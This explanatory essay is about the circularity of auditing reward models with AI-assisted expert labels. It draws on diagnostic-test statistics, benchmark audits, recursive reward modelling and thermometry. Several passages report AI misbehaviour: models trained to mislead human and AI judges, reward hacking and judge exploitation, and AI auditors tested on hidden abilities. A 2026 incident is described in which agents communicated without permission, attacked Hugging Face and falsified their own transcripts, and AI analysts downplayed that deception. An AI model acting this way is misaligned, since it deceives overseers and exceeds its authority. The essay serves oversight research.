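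The nine disputed cases show that the new test is better, but they exaggerate how much better. The new test is right in eight of them and the old test in one. Over all 220 people, the new test makes 8 mistakes and the old test 15.

If disagreements are settled unreliably, discrepant analysis can make almost any reward model look good. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin toss would raise the score. In the table's first row, the reward model and the reference disagree on 26% of pairs. Coin tosses would settle half of these in the model's favor, raising its score from 74% to 87%.

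Medical researchers still use versions of the procedure. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tests software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers treated every case on which the software and the radiologist's report agreed as settled, and the doctors who re-read the other cases could see the software's output. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after disputed results were retested. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports retesting better. An independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the earlier results, and the researchers reported its findings separately, leaving the main result unchanged.

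To correct the score properly, the auditor also has to send the umpire a random sample of agreements. In the table's second row, the reward model and the reference agree on 860 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose the umpire settles all 140 disagreements, finding the reward model right on 20 of them, and also examines 200 of the agreements. If both judges are wrong on 19 of the 200, the auditor can estimate about 82 shared errors among the 860. The reward model is then right on about

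$$860 - 82 + 20 = 798$$

pairs, or 80%, give or take about three percentage points. This takes 340 rulings instead of 1,000. In a larger example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 rulings on sampled specimens gave the same precision as about 1,450 without the sorting into agreements and disagreements.

This calculation needs a nearly perfect umpire, and the FDA insists that the umpire itself be a reference standard. Glasziou and colleagues can accept an imperfect one because they only want to know which test is better. An umpire who is right 70% of the time could show that, but among the 200 agreements this umpire would report about 54 false shared errors along with most of the 19 real ones.

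### What OpenAI's benchmark audits examined

The same problem arises when AI developers repair their benchmarks. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

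The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required details that were not in the problem description. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI had selected the 138 problems for being hard to pass, so the audit is strong evidence about them but gives little information about tests in the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty.

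An audit of failures is good at finding tests that reject correct solutions but often misses tests that accept wrong ones. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems and none of the 82 faulty ones. Removing the 82 would raise its score from 80% to 96%, but any wrong solutions among the 400 would still count as correct. OpenAI published no such corrected score and advised developers to stop reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorised solutions.

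METR's maintainers mainly examined fixes that passed, which OpenAI's engineers had not set out to check. They also reviewed 31 failed fixes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The difference from OpenAI's 59.4% probably comes mostly from how OpenAI chose its problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from it. Lenient tests were among the most common faults, and an audit of failures would miss most of them because models tend to pass such tests. Another test checked whether 3 was absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and expected the wrong answer, "false", so a correct program would fail and one that copied the original programmer's mistake would pass. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows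 up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve also found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed, though it makes a competing benchmark.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the AI's analysis, much as in the blind-then-assisted design. The AI-led review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249.

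The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-led review in 4.1%. Lenient tests let a model's mistakes count as correct, so this is a worrying place for AI assistance to fall short. However, OpenAI does not report that a third party judged the disagreements, so the engineers may have been too strict.

The remaining 445 tasks got no deeper review because the filter had not flagged them. In estimating that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, OpenAI therefore assumed that the filter missed few faults. If engineers had reviewed 100 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, OpenAI could have estimated how many faults the filter missed.

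### The case for switching and the case against

Blind labels are already wrong often enough to mislead, since the clinician tested by Recchia and colleagues and the developers in Tufano's experiment missed many flaws when they worked alone. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* explains that an imperfect reference limits how good a better test can look, so the problem grows as reward models improve. If blind labels are wrong on 20% of pairs, and their errors are independent of the model's, a perfect reward model scores 80% against them and one that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74%. In a small sample, an auditor could easily mistake that six-point difference for chance.

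Keeping unassisted labels with known noise may be safer than switching to assisted labels with hidden bias. An auditor can correct for the unassisted labels' errors if they are independent of the reward models' errors, but errors that assisted labels share with one candidate model can cause the wrong model to rank first.

But the correction works only if the auditor knows how often the blind labels are wrong. In the running example, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs scores 68% against blind labels that are wrong on 20%. An auditor who believes the labels are wrong on 15% will correct the score to 76%, and one who believes 25% will correct it to 86%. The second auditor's error is as large as that of an auditor who uses assisted labels with an error correlation of 0.5 and makes no correction. Even with the right error rate, chance variation in a sample of 1,000 pairs could move the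 corrected score by about five points either way.

To measure the error rate of blind labels, the auditor needs verified pairs, and can use the same pairs to measure how many of the reward model's mistakes the assisted experts repeat. Where pairs can be verified reliably, the auditor can therefore compare the two problems instead of choosing between blind and assisted labels on principle. Where they can't, the error rate of the blind labels isn't really known either. Blind labels still seem the better default there, because they cannot have picked up the critic's mistakes, although they may share some of the reward model's errors for other reasons.

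It isn't enough for assisted labels to win on the disputed pairs, because more accurate labels can still overstate a reward model's accuracy. Before replacing blind labels for some kind of output, an auditor should require two results on verified pairs:

- A fair umpire supports the assisted labels on clearly more than half of the disputed pairs.
- Each reward model under comparison is wrong on well under half of the assisted labels' mistakes, and on a similar share of them given its overall accuracy.

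The limit of one half comes from the agreement formula, and the comparison between reward models guards against a critic that favours its own family.

### Using assisted labels alongside blind ones

Assisted experts can be useful for finding errors even if their labels are unfit for measuring accuracy. If a critic suggests the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" and the expert sees the code wrongly open that file, the developer can fix the flaw and look for similar ones. It matters little whether the critic is independent, because the expert has seen the flaw directly. But the number of confirmed flaws is only a minimum, and it shouldn't go into an accuracy figure because the search wasn't random.

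To estimate the reward model's accuracy, the auditor can use blind labels on a random sample, and correct the estimate if verified pairs have shown how often those labels are wrong. If blind labels are expensive, experts could label a large set with assistance and a random part of it blind. The FDA recommends a related design for evaluating medical tests when the best standard is too costly to use on everyone. All the subjects get a cheaper comparison, a subset also gets the reference standard, and the estimates are then adjusted. The adjusted estimates are only as trustworthy as the standard used on the subset, so an umpire should settle part of that subset wherever one exists.

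Auditors can also report both scores. In the running example, the reward model scores 68% with blind labels and 86% with assisted labels, and its true accuracy of 80% lies between them. That won't always be the case, because both scores can be too high if the unaided experts also share many of the reward model's errors. But readers can see from the 18-point difference that the result depends heavily on the critic, which they couldn't see from either score alone. The report should also give the number of disputed pairs and the umpire's rulings on them.

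Scoring the reward model only on pairs where the blind and assisted labels agree will probably make the score too high, because these are likely to be the easier pairs. The FDA warns of a similar bias when researchers discard unclear test results. An auditor who can't settle a disputed pair should keep it and calculate the score twice, once with each label.

A decision to switch applies only to the kinds of output, the critic and the reward models that the auditor tested. Assisted labels might be good enough for short programs and still unsuitable for medical advice, and a new reward model built from the critic's base model could share errors with the critic that earlier reward models didn't. Auditors who switch should therefore keep collecting some blind labels. Without them, an umpire would have no disagreements between blind and assisted labels to settle.

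## The circularity of checking AI with AI-assisted judgement

Blind labels become less useful as AI outputs outgrow the experts who check them. *Confirmation bias* describes this as a dependency trap. People most want AI's help where expert judgement is unreliable, but they need reliable judgement to know whether the help is any good. If auditors give the experts an AI critic, AI helps to produce the labels that check AI, and the labels can come to depend on the models under audit in several ways:

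| Loop | What closes it | What would open it |
|---|---|---|
| The critic and the reward model share a base model | Both inherit the same gaps in knowledge | Evidence that neither model produced, such as the result of running code |
| The critic learns from people's ratings of critiques | Raters can reward a critique for being convincing | Flaws that somebody planted or confirmed beforehand |
| Developers use assisted labels to train the reward model and again to audit it | The critic's regular mistakes are in both sets of labels | Blind or verified labels for the audit |
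| Experts work with the critic for months | Their unaided judgement may change | Comparison with experts who have never used the critic |
| Developers train a language model against the reward model | Training favours outputs that the reward model overrates | Verified tests of the trained model's own outputs |

### Loops in the making of the labels

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, and their later training overlapped. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT's reward model on comparisons of critiques and as much ChatGPT data as their computing budget allowed. The people who rated the critiques came from the same pool as those who rated ChatGPT's answers, so both models could learn the same biases from them. A critic from another developer only partly solves this, since leading models make many of the same mistakes.

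Critiques are also hard to rate. McAleese and colleagues point out that raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim or notice an important problem that every critique missed. Raters tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Planted bugs make the ratings more consistent, but raters still have to judge a critique's other claims unaided.

Saunders and colleagues faced a version of this problem when measuring how well a model could point out flaws. Their main measure relied on a person to decide which critiques were valid, so the person's knowledge contributed to the model's score. An alternative measure replaced the person with a model that predicted how helpful people would find each critique. They expected the two measures to agree for very large models, which should easily learn people's ratings. Such a model would also learn people's mistaken ratings.

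Holding back fresh pairs for an audit doesn't help much if a developer uses assisted labels both to train a reward model and to audit it. Suppose assisted experts mislabel 10% of pairs, 4% through scattered slips and 6% because the critic misleads them in the same way on one kind of pair. A reward model that learned everything in these labels except the slips would be wrong on 6% of new pairs. It would score 96% against fresh assisted labels, but its true accuracy would be 94%. The audit would count all of its real mistakes as correct, and the 4% marked wrong would be pairs the model had judged correctly.

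Experiments with AI judges support this distinction between slips and regular mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using another model's verdicts as the reward. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the trained model repeated the mistake mostly on that question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

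Mistakes carried over to the trained model much more when they affected a whole kind of question. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took another set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The resulting model refused 5% of the new questions when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

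They trained language models directly on verdicts, so a reward model trained on experts' labels might behave differently. But the result suggests that a low error rate in assisted labels offers little reassurance if the errors are concentrated in one kind of output. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones.

Long use of a critic could also change how experts judge without it. No published study appears to have followed expert labellers over time, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before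 its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The study also measured how much doctors noticed, not what they considered a good result.

Still, a blind label from an expert who has used a critic for a year may not be as good as one from before they started using it. Auditors could ask these experts to relabel some old pairs without AI, and give the same pairs to experts who have never used the critic. If only the regular users have moved towards the critic's verdicts, and verified answers don't support the change, the critic has probably influenced their judgement.

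### How training moves outputs towards shared errors

An audit describes the outputs that experts happened to label, but developers then use the reward model to change the outputs. Suppose that 2% of a language model's answers contain a flaw that the reward model scores above any sound answer. If the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the highest scorer, the flaw will appear in

$$1-0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

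of the chosen answers. With 64 answers to choose from, it will appear in 73%. Assisted experts who recognise the flaw will notice the decline when they label the chosen answers. If the critic and the experts share the reward model's error, their labels will show an improvement instead.

Reinforcement learning can make a flaw that the reward model rewards more common in what the model writes. Testing the reward model alone can't show which flaws will spread. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a flaw only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. For example, some AI judges accept a lone opening bracket as a correct answer, but this does no harm until a model in training happens to write one.

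Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the models chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

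Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. On items that the model got wrong both times, they accepted its answer this often:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
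| Questions | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the models' accuracy barely improved. Models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the cause was the gap between the reward and true correctness. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Wrong programs had usually failed the evaluators' first test before training, but afterwards they often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

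These evaluators had little time and no AI help, and an AI critic might have found some of the errors. But Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI assistance don't test it on errors that training has made hard to spot. Detection rates measured on ordinary or planted flaws may therefore overstate how well assisted experts would do on outputs optimised against a reward model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, answers satisfied evaluators more but contained more misleading language.

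Later experiments replaced the human evaluators with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges not used in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers afterwards. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even a panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

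The accuracy was so low because Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The gap reached 74 points with this format, but only about 9 when the model could reason and got most answers right. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where models are often wrong, which include many of the tasks experts need help with.

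When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Experts could do the same by solving the problem before reading the response. This is stricter than a blind label, which an expert can give after reading a persuasive response. But the judge in this experiment could solve about 93% of the problems on its own, and the method offers much less protection on problems that the expert can't solve.

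Training can also exaggerate a judge's errors. In Yue and Vance's experiments, one trained model refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this, because it rejected nearly all of the same training answers. The usual statistics didn't reveal the problem either, because the models refused about as many questions they could answer as models trained with random rejections did, but their refusals were concentrated on a few kinds of question.

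Stronger judges may only delay the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a model family, models learned to exploit weaker judges faster during training. But the wrong answers in Zhou's study fooled a judge more than three times the size of the model that wrote them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a more promising safeguard. A system called SPELL checks updates to its AI verifier against questions that a fixed rule can score. This limits the verifier's errors on such questions, but it could still go wrong on others.

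### When each step rests on something people can check

The main reply to the charge of circularity is that experts don't have to trust an AI critic if they can check its comments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) developed this idea into a procedure called recursive reward modelling. People first train a simple AI system using their own judgement. That system helps them judge the outputs of a more capable one, which then helps them judge the next. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an AI system that writes fantasy novels but doesn't have time to read every draft. AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants first.

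The argument resembles a proof by induction. If the first system is trustworthy and each step preserves this property, the last system is trustworthy too. The argument assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an example from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

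The assumption holds when a critic suggests a suspicious path for the file-opening function, because the expert can test it. But if the critic misses the flaw, the expert has no path to test, and a single path can prove that the function is unsafe but not that it is safe. The computer science example has the same limit, because nobody knows a method that always gives a short, easily checked proof that a network has no such route. Checking comments therefore protects the labels much better against the critic's false alarms than against the flaws it misses, which the reward model is likely to miss too.

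The argument also fails when a flaw is spread over many steps. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such bugs. Suppose a long report's conclusion depends on 50 independent assumptions, each with a 98% chance of being right. An expert who checks them one at a time will find every one reasonable, but the chance that all 50 are right is only 36%. The critic can't point to a faulty line, because the problem is the number of assumptions.

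There are also critiques that no expert can check. An AI critic might predict from a statistical pattern across thousands of molecules that a proposed drug will be toxic. Without an experiment, the expert can only decide whether to trust the prediction, so the label again depends on the critic.

Leike and colleagues warn that people must also divide the judging into parts that cover everything important. If the assistants check a novel's plot, grammar and characters but not whether it copies other books, training could reward copying. They suggest that another AI system could look for missing parts, but it might miss the same parts that people did.

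They leave open whether errors grow as the procedure repeats. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let e_k be the share of wrong labels at step k, b the share of new errors that each step adds, and a the number of errors that each earlier error causes at the next step:

$$e_k = b + a\,e_{k-1}$$

If *b* is 2% and *a* is 0.5, errors rise from 2% to 3% and then 3.5%, and never exceed 4%. If *a* is 1.2 instead, they pass 10% at the fourth step. Yue and Vance's results suggest that *a* may be small for isolated mistakes and above one for mistakes about a whole kind of question. Checks that people can carry out themselves would lower *a*. Nobody appears to have measured *a* over several steps with human experts. CriticGPT covers only the first step, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know whether critiques would work for later steps.

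### How scientists improved thermometers without a perfect one

Circular checking doesn't always prevent progress. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, but they needed a reliable thermometer to measure that. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and still give different readings in between, and nobody had a better instrument to settle which was right.

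In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing one already known to be accurate. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he varied the density of the air. This counted against mercury as a precise standard, although it didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate.

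Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to develop a better one, and then use that to correct the first. The earliest standard for temperature was people's sense of hot and cold. Thermometers had to agree with it in obvious cases before anyone would trust them, but they later showed where it was misleading.

Agreement between different methods helped scientists measure temperatures too high for ordinary thermometers. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Other researchers estimated temperatures from the expansion of platinum and from the heat that hot metal gave up to cold water. Their results roughly agreed with each other and were far below Wedgwood's, and scientists eventually abandoned his scale.

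An auditor can use verified pairs as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, and compare results from blinded experts, executed tests and critics from several developers. None of these methods has to be perfect if their errors have different causes, because their disagreements then show where to investigate.

The comparison with Regnault's thermometers fails because auditors have few judges whose errors are independent. Regnault could change the glass or the air in his thermometers and see whether the readings changed. Two experts who consult the same AI critic may both adopt its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

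The other, more serious difference is that training changes a language model's outputs to suit the reward model, whereas a furnace doesn't change to suit the thermometer. Instruments that agreed on the old outputs may all be wrong about the new ones, as Zhou's three families of judges often were. Auditors therefore have to repeat the comparison after each round of training, using the newly trained model's outputs.

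### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to rely on AI to examine AI. It investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents.

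METR describes its AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action. Semafor compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the job. The second analyst was the same kind of system as the first, and its review made the account less accurate.

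The investigators could check the analysis most thoroughly when they had facts from another source. To test whether the transcripts covered most of the agents' activity, they had an analyst search the transcripts for where an agent had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more, according to the methods appendix, which Redwood Research also published. This fits the reasoning behind recursive reward modelling, since a proposed match is much easier to check than to find. A separate method gave a consistent estimate of how much activity was missing.

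An earlier version of this test showed that the first set of transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, estimated the share at about 30%, and provided a much fuller set. Without the test, the investigators might have drawn their conclusions from the first set.

They also had to estimate when each action took place. To test the estimates, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the others, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, but the known times were clustered together, so this did little to test the estimates in long stretches without known times. They therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

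METR's researchers had no comparable check on questions of judgement, such as how deceptive the agents had been. They read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but the AI analysts had usually chosen the excerpts. An early search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and a later search found at least 96 transcripts with such falsification. METR found no specific case of an AI analyst lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

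Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on a different set of transcripts that people had already labelled. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained hidden abilities, such an auditor would find about 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms. They conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't yet suitable when people need to catch almost every case. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

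METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its analysts' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. It is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.
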